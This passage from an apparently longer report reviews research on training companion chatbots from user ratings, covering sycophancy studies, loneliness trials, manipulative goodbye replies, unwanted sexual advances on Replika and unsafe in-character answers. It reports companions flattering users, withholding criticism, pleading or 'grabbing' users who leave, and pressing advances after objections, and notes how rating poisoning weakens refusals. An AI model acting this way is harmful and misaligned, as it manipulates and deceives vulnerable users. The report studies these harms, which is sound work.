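Scott and Roberts had hundreds of thousands of scored comments, but a small app's users produce far fewer ratings. Suppose an app serves 50,000 replies a day and users rate 1% of them, about the rate Chai reported. If 5% of those 500 ratings are negative, the team gets 25 negative labels a day across all characters and topics. If one reply in a thousand is about medication, and users rate those replies like any others, the team gets a negative label on a medication reply about once every 40 days.

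| Label | Number per day | Time to collect 1,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive ratings | 475 | about 3 days |
| Negative ratings | 25 | 64 days |
| All ratings of replies about medication | 0.5 | about 9 years |
| Negative ratings of replies about medication | 0.025 | about 175 years |

Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs used 1,600 examples each. This app would collect that many liked messages in less than four days, which would be enough data to weaken its model's refusals. Collecting as many disliked messages would take two months. A reply about medication would get a thumbs-down only once every 40 days on average, and that rating might come from someone annoyed at hearing good advice.

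Giving the rare negative labels more weight adds no information. Under the recommended KTO weighting, each thumbs-down in this app would count for about 13 to 19 thumbs-up, so one mistaken tap could cancel more than a dozen sincere ones.

### Ratings given in bad faith

With so few negative labels, a single user can have a lot of influence. Someone who gives 25 thumbs-down a day would supply half of the app's negative ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* reports that one ordinary user could cause lasting changes to a model for everyone, including making it present false claims as fact. Training on ratings can therefore change a model's factual claims as well as its tone.

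In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta compared ways for BlenderBot to learn from a mixture of helpful users and trolls. Methods that judged each user's whole record generally worked better than methods that judged each message separately, because a troll tends to misbehave repeatedly. A small team can apply the same idea by limiting how many ratings any one account contributes and checking accounts whose ratings differ sharply from everyone else's, though this won't stop someone who uses many accounts.

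### Safeguards a small team could afford

The easiest precaution is to leave the model's weights alone until there is enough data, and to use ratings only to choose between candidate replies or versions. A team that does fine-tune can use LoRA with a low learning rate and keep the old version so it can go back.

A small team can also add examples of good refusals to the training data. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5's rate of the most harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Using 1,000 examples did no better, and the rate stayed far above the original 5.5%. The team can have the model write the refusals instead of paying people to write them. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that human-written refusals made its model refuse too often and forget other skills. Instructing the model to write its own refusals and using those as the preferred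 answers avoided both problems.

Zhao and colleagues used ten characters to compare several remedies for the safety lost when a model is fine-tuned for role-play. Llama 3's average refusal rate on three safety tests fell from 95% to 73% after fine-tuning. Mixing in safety examples raised it to 77%. The team's own method finds the training examples that most resemble unsafe behaviour for each character and penalises the model for drifting from the original on those examples. This raised the rate to 87% with no loss in role-play quality. A third method, which steers the model while it writes, raised the rate to 94% but lost more than half of the improvement in role-play.

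Testing takes little work, because several sets of harmful requests are public. The team should run them after every retraining, with the model playing its villains as well as its gentler characters. It should also ask factual questions in the voice of someone who is sad and mistaken, since standard tests missed the problems in Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models. Cao and colleagues' probe is a quick additional check because it needs no generated answers. Its readings from just before an answer would begin ranked each model's fine-tuned versions fairly accurately by how much their refusals had weakened. A judge model can also screen the training data, but Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour could survive this filtering or take a subtler form.

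One advantage of having few negative ratings is that a person can read them all. At two minutes each, 25 a day would take less than an hour. A reader who sees the whole conversation can tell a dull reply from a good correction that the user didn't want to hear, and can keep the correction from entering the training data as a bad example.

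## Whether people rate highly what is good for them

Reading every thumbs-down won't help a small team find bad advice that users liked. To learn how often people approve of such advice, researchers have to measure both how people rate a chatbot and how it affects those same people.

### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the posters, while GPT-4o had taken their side. Each participant read one reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the forum, then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel. The first experiment also varied the reply's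 tone, and the second varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it.

In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The team made one version sycophantic, endorsing people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and made another disapprove of people's actions. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed participants' answers on a seven-point scale.

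| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave higher ratings to the replies that left them less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more. In their messages to that person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

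A warm, human-like tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. The endorsement changed their minds, so a company could keep a companion's warmth and still train it not to side with the user automatically.

The preference for sycophancy was clearer here than in the public preference datasets, perhaps because each participant saw only one kind of advice instead of comparing answers side by side.

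The experiments measured intentions after a single exchange, not whether anyone later apologised to a friend. In the live chats, nobody else had judged who was at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Because the alternative was an AI that disapproved, we can't tell whether people liked the flattery or disliked the criticism.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a milder comparison, a neutral AI that offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. People who used the sycophantic AI felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those who used the neutral one.

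But they were also less satisfied with their dealings with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent just as much time with others. The neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the AI, while in the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points. Ibrahim and colleagues think that friends and family compared poorly with an AI that so easily made people feel understood. Ratings of the AI itself would never show this drop in satisfaction. The drop is small, and the team planned the measure as exploratory, so the finding needs repeating.

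### Liking a companion less and missing it more

A chatbot can also please people by acting like a friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied this trait in small steps. They trained a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and applied it to Llama 3.1 70B at different strengths. At −1 the model was cold and formal, and at 0 it was unchanged. At +1 it joked, claimed to have feelings and life experiences, and expressed interest in building a relationship.

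The team randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one of five strengths. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Measure | Average difference | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 to 4 |
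| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not detectable) | Stable |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking models |

Over time, people liked the friendly models less and the formal ones more, but they did not find it correspondingly easier to part from the friendly ones. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, where people can keep wanting something they like less and less. They classified 23% of participants as showing this pattern, with one extra case for every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

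These cases reflect trends in questionnaire answers, not diagnoses of dependence. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily chats. A behavioural test was less clear. At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the model, but on average those with friendly models were no more likely to.

Ratings and attachment both peaked at a strength of about 0.5 and were lower at 1. Training on such ratings would therefore lead to roughly the strength that made people most attached, rather than to the most effusive companion. The team estimates that the median model released in 2025 was already at 0.28.

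None of this affected well-being much. After four weeks, the friendly and formal groups had the same emotional health (a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being) and showed no detectable difference in loneliness and social connection. The friendly models put people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this effect faded over the month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The trial lasted only a month and involved short sessions with members of the general public, so it is weak evidence about lonely people who talk to a companion for hours.

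### Whether companions relieve loneliness

The best evidence is for short-term relief. In a week-long experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before a chat and about 7.6 points lower afterwards. Participants had expected the chatbot to help less than it did. Loneliness also fell gradually in the control group, possibly because the daily check-ins felt caring. A drop straight after a chat matters to someone having a bad evening, but it doesn't show that they will be less lonely a month later.

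*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) looked for a longer-term effect by having 183 people either chat with a companion or play word games for 21 days. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot in the following four weeks. With about 90 people in each group, though, the trial could easily have missed a benefit or harm smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

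Surveys of people who chose to use companions have found less favorable results. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chats. Intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, but people who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than people who used them for other purposes, especially if they used them intensively or confided in them a lot. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but there was no sign that it made up for the missing relationships.

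The study's design doesn't support a causal claim, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They surveyed each person only once, so companionship may have lowered people's well-being, or unhappy people may have sought companionship. Everyone in the sample had also used the app for more than a month and talked to at least three characters, which leaves out people who tried it and quit, whether because it hadn't helped or because they no longer needed it. Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), is therefore stronger than the evidence, even with its "may".

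A follow-up survey gives only limited evidence on whether heavy use lowers well-being. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Living with AI Companions*, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end. There was a very small indirect link: heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey spent less time with people and felt worse. But the second survey measured use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also did not take the second survey.

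*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), an article on the news site PsyPost, describes another year-long study. Lonely people turned to chatbots for company, and those who did so tended to become lonelier. Loneliness and chatbot use may reinforce each other, though a survey can't rule out other causes, such as a divorce or a move to a new city.

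The trials show brief relief and no lasting benefit, while the surveys suggest a possible harm that no experiment has confirmed. The trials also assigned people a companion, and someone who chooses one because they have nobody else might benefit more or become more dependent.

### The case for trusting users

The user who plans to resign tomorrow may know that her companion flatters her. Perhaps her sister has already asked how she will pay the rent, and tonight the user just wants to hear that she is brave. If so, her thumbs-up accurately reflects what she wanted, and a company that discounts it replaces her idea of what is good for her with its own.

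Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Some users detected flattery from ChatGPT by giving it deliberately weak ideas, asking the same question in different ways or comparing its answers with another model's. Some wrote instructions to make it more critical. Others, who were dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, sought affirmation. Noshin and colleagues conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake.

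Many users don't notice sycophancy, unlike the people who discuss it on Reddit. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Those who thought it more objective were also more strongly influenced by its flattery.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 people a more informed choice. The participants talked to the sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, without labels, and then chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI. The usual reasons for choosing it were feeling understood and finding it easy to talk to, whereas people who preferred the challenging AI more often cited the objectivity of its advice. Many people apparently value validation for its own sake and don't mistake it for good advice.

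But 45% chose one of the other two. A company that trains a single model on everyone's ratings would give these people the companion the majority preferred, which hardly respects their choices. The paternalism objection therefore supports letting users choose more than it supports training on pooled ratings.

A flattering model can be paternalistic too, because a user can't knowingly choose comfort over criticism if she doesn't know the model is withholding criticism. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models posts from the same Reddit forum, first as a stranger's story and then as the user's own. When a model had judged the stranger to be in the wrong, it withheld that judgment from the user in 28% to 46% of cases, depending on the model. The models often avoided the question instead of openly agreeing with the user. Most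 became more sycophantic when they had information about the user's feelings, and loneliness and distress had the largest effects.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose as a compromise an optional mode that developers would train for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether they wanted an assistant that carries out requests, one that thinks problems through with them or one that challenges them. The model would have to explain its objections, and the user could overrule it. This largely answers the charge of paternalism, but it would help less with people who don't realise they are being flattered, since they have no reason to switch the mode on.

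### Asking again later

A company can ask the user again once she has seen how things turned out, rather than replace her judgment with its own. If she is still glad of the encouragement a month after resigning, that is a much better reason to train on it than a thumbs-up on the night she received it.

*RLHS* (2025) tested this idea in a simulated marketplace. The researchers trained one version of Llama 3 8B on immediate feedback and another on feedback that took into account a simulation of what happened next. People were at first marginally more satisfied with the version trained on immediate feedback, but after they learned the outcome, they were more satisfied with the other one. Unlike a purchase, though, most companion chats don't have a fairly clear outcome.

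Thumbs-up ratings from real users show a similar pattern. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

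The share fell below the usual level when there were signs that the AI had actually led people to act against their values. Some users regretted sending messages the AI had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me". But the share did not fall below that level when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Hindsight corrects a rating only if the person has found out that something went wrong. Someone who still believes a conspiracy theory that the AI confirmed may be just as grateful a month later.

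Asking the same question later can also change how strongly ratings favour a trait. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking models' lead on engagement fell by 62% over twenty sessions. If the reward gap in the opening example shrank by as much, the drift-penalty setting that raised flattery from 30% to 76% would raise it to only 48%. Best-of-4 would still raise it to 76%, because its effect doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

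The wording of the rating question also matters. Participants found the relationship-seeking models more engaging but not more helpful, so asking "Was this helpful?" might discourage a companion from becoming too familiar. It would not discourage flattery, because Ibrahim and colleagues' participants also rated the sycophantic AI as more helpful.

Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring clarity, regret and progress towards the user's own goals. A few weeks later, the app could ask the user who wanted to resign, "Did you act on what your companion said about your job? Would you want the same advice again?" These questions don't assume that resigning was a mistake. The app could ask someone who came for a love story a simpler question, such as whether she is glad she spent the time on it.

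Like retention, these answers are better suited to comparing two versions of a companion in an A/B test than to training a reward model. A company would need roughly 400 answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the drop in social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. If one user in ten replied, it would have to ask 4,000 people per version, well below the 10,000 in each of Chai's longer tests.

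Users' later judgments are also biased. People who have left the app may not reply, and those who remain may have grown attached to it. Kirk and colleagues' participants were keener to seek AI companionship in future after a month with a relationship-seeking model. The company should therefore also ask about life outside the app, such as how satisfied users are with the time they spend with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial found a negative effect of sycophancy by asking that question.

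## What deployed companion apps show

Replika sometimes asks users, "How does this conversation make you feel?", and lets them pick better, the same or worse. The company tells users that their answers help train its AI for the whole Replika community. This question comes closer to measuring well-being than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down does, but the app asks it during the conversation rather than weeks later. If the user who plans to resign has just heard that she is brave, she can honestly answer "better", and training on that answer would reward the same flattery as her thumbs-up.

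A statement like this confirms that a company trains on user signals, but it doesn't show how much the training changed its chatbot. Outside researchers can measure how an app behaves, but training on user signals is only one of several possible causes of a clinging or flirtatious reply.

### What the companies have disclosed

Replika's users can also upvote or downvote a message, or mark it as loved, funny, offensive or meaningless. Replika describes this feedback as the easiest way for users to teach their companion. If a companion seems different after an update, Replika recommends chatting and reacting until it feels like itself again. This sounds like personalisation, where a vote affects only the voter's own companion. Answers to the mood question, however, apparently help train a model that all users share. Replika may well use votes for both purposes.

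The clearest statement about the model itself is an older Reddit post by Eugenia Kuyda, the chief executive of Replika's maker, Luka, cited in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025). Kuyda wrote that as of August 2021 the app used the company's own version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on user feedback. It is unknown how Luka trains Replika's current model or which messages it counts as good.

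The evidence for Character.AI is second-hand. Blockchain.News, summarising the company's account of its Kaiju language models, lists reinforcement learning based on user feedback among the steps that make the models safe. "User feedback" could mean ratings, retries or written complaints. Since this training is listed as a safety step, the company may have used it mainly to penalise offensive messages rather than to reward popular ones.

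Character.AI has also been moving away from building its own models. Its founders left for Google in August 2024, according to Contrary Research. *Character.AI Open Sources pipeling-sft* (2025) describes a tool the company developed to explore better ways to fine-tune DeepSeek V3, a large open model.

 

Blockchain.News' *Character.ai Unveils Efficient Techniques for Large-Scale Pretraining* reports that Character.ai was shifting towards reinforcement learning on open-source models by December 2025. Audits from 2025 may therefore describe models that the app no longer uses.

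*Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, a blog post by engineers, explains in more detail how such training can work. It names no company, so it isn't evidence about any particular app. Users "swipe" to see alternative replies and continue with the one they like, which produces hundreds of billions of tokens of data a day. The engineers fine-tune on the chosen replies, then use reinforcement learning with reward models that predict further turns in the conversation and whether the user will return the next day or week. They regard the retention rewards as experimental, and they are right to treat the high accuracy of their retention predictions as a possible warning sign, because a model can identify loyal users without learning which replies keep them loyal.

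### Six possible causes

The same behaviour can come from the base model, the character's description, the company's system prompt, the conversation so far, a deliberate product feature or training on user signals.

| Possible cause | Clinging | Sexual advances | Constant affirmation | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Dramatic partings in fiction | Romance and erotica in its training text | Flattery learned as an assistant | Weak refusals |
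| Character description | A lonely or jealous character | A flirt or a lover | A partner who adores the user | A villain |
| System prompt | "Keep the chat going" | "Be romantic" | "Be supportive" | "Never break character" |
| Earlier turns | The character has already pleaded | The chat has been flirtatious | The character has been full of praise | The story has turned violent |
| Product design | A feature for winning back users who leave | Erotic pictures for subscribers | A paid romantic mode | No filter on replies |
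| User signals | Users answer the pleas | Users upvote flirting | Users upvote praise | Users retry after refusals |

These causes can reinforce one another. For example, a creator might describe a character as lonely, the model might portray loneliness the way novels do, and the company might train on the replies users send out of pity. Descriptions can also be long. Character.AI's Lorebook feature, which AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* dates to 2026, lets creators attach backstories that persist across chats.

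### When users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that users said goodbye before closing the app in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye.

The team then tested how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 chats per app, GPT-4o played the user and, after four exchanges, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers checked each reply for attempts to keep the user from leaving. They found such attempts in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. They found none in the replies from Flourish.

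The most common tactic, in about a third of these cases, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" without trying to make anyone stay, so the 37.4% includes some fairly innocent replies. But in about 5% of all replies from the five apps, the character used physical or coercive restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

Imitation of earlier turns is an unlikely cause, because the conversations were short and the simulated user kept them casual. The characters' descriptions could explain more. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the team picked popular characters at random, so some of the differences between apps may come from the characters.

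Two further experiments suggest how user signals could reward companions for discouraging users from leaving. In one, 1,161 adults talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six scripted replies. They could then leave or keep talking. In the other, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
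|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Suggestion that it is too early to leave | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Plea that the character needs the user | 0.93 | 70.0 |

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger prompted some of the extra messages. Enjoyment did not explain why people kept writing. The team read 250 of the continued conversations and found that about three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving. With a label that counts replies, messages such as "You can't stop me" would be recorded as successes.

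Chai's best continuation label counted a message as good only if the user sent at least two more. In the experiment, only curiosity hooks drew more than two further messages on average, so this label would favour them and reward pleading or grabbing much less. Training on retention might not remove the hooks either, since they did not increase people's stated intention to quit. But those intentions were about an imaginary app, so they are weak evidence of what users would do.

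Chai's low rate in the audit suggests that rewarding a user signal such as replies is not enough to cause clinging. The company has described selecting replies by how likely users are to answer them, yet its characters clung least among the five commercial apps. However, the team tested Chai through an interface for automated access, which may not match the app exactly.

Training on users' heart reactions made Meta's assistant say "bye" too often, so apps that discourage users from leaving probably don't learn to do so mainly from signals like those. Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't have to discourage users from leaving, but its purpose and business model differ from those of the other apps, and presumably its instructions do too. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' prompts or fine-tuning.

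They also argue that these tactics fit the US Federal Trade Commission's definition of dark patterns, which are designs that subvert or impair consumers' autonomy. That definition seems to depend on how a design affects consumers, so a regulator might be able to act against manipulative goodbyes without showing how a company trained its model.

### Unwanted sexual advances

Namvarpour and colleagues collected 154,315 Google Play reviews of Replika from September 2017 to October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews, kept the 35,105 with negative sentiment, and used GPT-3.5 to find complaints of sexual harassment. After they checked its selections by hand, 800 reviews remained, 2.3% of the negative ones.

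This is not the share of users who had the problem, because most users don't write reviews and GPT-3.5 may have missed some complaints. Other samples lean towards satisfied users. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, where many reported benefits and few reported harm. But that community is supportive and mostly discusses ChatGPT, so its members aren't typical of Replika's users either.

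Among the 800 complaints, 177 described a character that kept behaving inappropriately, often after the user had objected. Another 106 mentioned unwanted exchanges of photos, and 79 described advances early in the relationship, sometimes within the first few messages. In 21 reviews, the users said they were minors. A further 85 described failed safeguards, with advances continuing after the user had downvoted them, told the character to stop or chosen a relationship such as "friend" or "brother".

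Product design clearly explains part of this. In 93 reviews, users complained that romantic or sexual messages led to an offer of a paid subscription, sometimes with a blurred picture as bait. Votes can't create a paywall. Complaints surged around September 2022, when Replika's characters gained the ability to send selfies. They peaked at 2.97% of a month's reviews when the company added erotic selfies of male characters in December 2022. (The paper also dates the peak to December 2023, but its data end before then.)

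Italy's data protection authority then barred Replika from using Italian users' personal data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. The company restricted erotic roleplay, and complaints fell significantly. This change apparently stopped much of the behaviour, whatever its cause.

At least one other roleplay app uses pictures to increase engagement. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) write in *Unveiling the Impact of Multi-Modal Interactions on User Engagement* that their platform shares images for this purpose, depending on how deep the conversation has gone. Conversations with text and images averaged 24 turns, compared with 15 for text alone. But longer conversations have more chances to include a picture, so the images may not have caused the whole difference.

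Votes could still have contributed to the verbal advances that Replika's characters made. Some users wanted a romantic partner and presumably upvoted flirting. Suppose flirtatious messages had received 800 upvotes and 200 downvotes. If a user who wanted a friend added ten downvotes, the share of upvotes would fall only from 80% to 79%, and a model trained on everyone's votes would keep flirting with her. But her downvotes would also seem to have no effect if Replika hardly used votes in training.

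Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that Replika's move from GPT-3 to its own fine-tuned GPT-2 may have contributed to a rise in complaints. The move changed both the base model and the training at once, so we can't tell from the rise which one mattered. Complaints had begun in 2017, well before Replika used either model.

### Harmful answers in character

Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, put 5,000 questions from a safety benchmark to characters on 16 platforms, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. On each platform, they divided the questions among 100 popular characters, and then among another 100 characters. An automatic judge rated 65.1% of the answers unsafe on average, with platforms ranging from 39% to about 80%. Ten general-purpose models averaged 17.7%, and none exceeded 25%.

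The comparison is uneven because the general-purpose models had no character to play. A villain who explains how to commit fraud may be staying in character, but the instructions could work just as well outside the story. A fairer test would have the general-purpose models play the same characters.

Cruel, vain or corrupt characters gave unsafe answers about 13 percentage points more often than their platform's average, and humble, optimistic or diplomatic ones about 10 points less often. On an average platform, though, the gentler characters would still answer unsafely about 55% of the time, three times the rate of the general-purpose models. Unpleasant personalities therefore can't explain most of the gap between companion apps and general-purpose models. The rest could come from roleplay itself, the system prompt, a base model with weak refusals, or fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals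 even when the training examples are harmless.

Popular characters had higher unsafe rates than the others on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Users may prefer characters with fewer inhibitions. User signals can therefore cause harm even without training, because an app that lists its most popular characters first will steer newcomers towards the less safe ones. If the company also trains on its chats, those characters will supply more of the data.

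In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the character description. They built a research platform with characters modelled on popular ones from Character.AI and ran them on GPT-4.1, without further training for companionship. Over a week, 102 adults chatted with the characters, and the researchers still flagged some of the content as risky. When this content appeared and how long it lasted varied more among people who started the study with problems such as depression, loneliness or anxiety.

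So a general-purpose model with a character description is enough to produce some risky conversations. Deng and colleagues didn't test a version trained on companion users' signals, so their study can't show how much such training would add to the risk. OpenAI may also have used ChatGPT users' ratings when it trained GPT-4.1. Asking these characters Wei and colleagues' 5,000 questions would at least show how much of the 47-point gap between the platforms and the general-purpose models comes from playing a role.

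### Constant affirmation

None of these audits measured how often a companion agrees with a user who is wrong. The nearest figure comes from Wei and colleagues' questions about misconceptions and false beliefs. The median platform gave unsafe answers to about 60% of them, while the rate for general-purpose models was close to zero. But a character that makes up a false claim on request may not endorse the user's own mistakes.

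Affirmation in companion apps is particularly hard to trace to training on user signals, because general assistants already flatter people before a companion company adapts them. Information about the user can increase the flattery, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found. And if a user has described her companion as always taking her side, he is following instructions when he praises her plan to resign.

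An auditor could present that plan to the base model alone, to the base model with the companion's description, and to the app. If the app endorsed it much more often than the base model with the same description, the likely causes would be the system prompt and the company's training. Each trial would need a new conversation, so that earlier praise couldn't influence the answer.

### Comparing versions of an app

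Outsiders can change a character's description and the conversation, and they can run the base model themselves if it is open. They usually can't remove the company's system prompt or undo its training. Their best chance to see the effect of that training comes when the company announces a change to it, such as no longer using votes as a reward.

An auditor who had been sending an app the same scripted goodbyes every week could then compare the replies from before and after the change. The auditor would need about 300 goodbyes from before the change and 300 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in clinging from Replika's 31% to 21%. De Freitas and colleagues sent 200 to each app. The auditor would also need to know what else had changed. For example, the April 2025 update in which OpenAI added its thumbs reward also changed ChatGPT's memory and training data.

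Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, made a comparison of this kind around the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, tracking the daily mood and topics of posts in the same Reddit community that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied. This can show how people reacted to the new model, but not how the model's replies had changed. GPT-5 also differed from its predecessor in much more than its use of ratings.

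A company could get a clearer answer by optimising versions of one chatbot for different signals and comparing them, as Meta's researchers did with BlenderBot data in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. To study clinging, a companion company could train one version on votes, another on continued conversations and a third on neither, then test all three with the same characters, system prompt and scripted goodbyes.

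Lawsuits could reveal such tests, if companies have run them. Deng and colleagues recount that in late 2024, the parents of a 14-year-old boy sued Character.AI after he reportedly died by suicide following emotionally charged conversations with one of its characters. Chat logs can show what a character wrote to a user, but to find out whether user signals made those messages more likely, a court would also need the company's records of what it rewarded and how earlier versions of the model replied.
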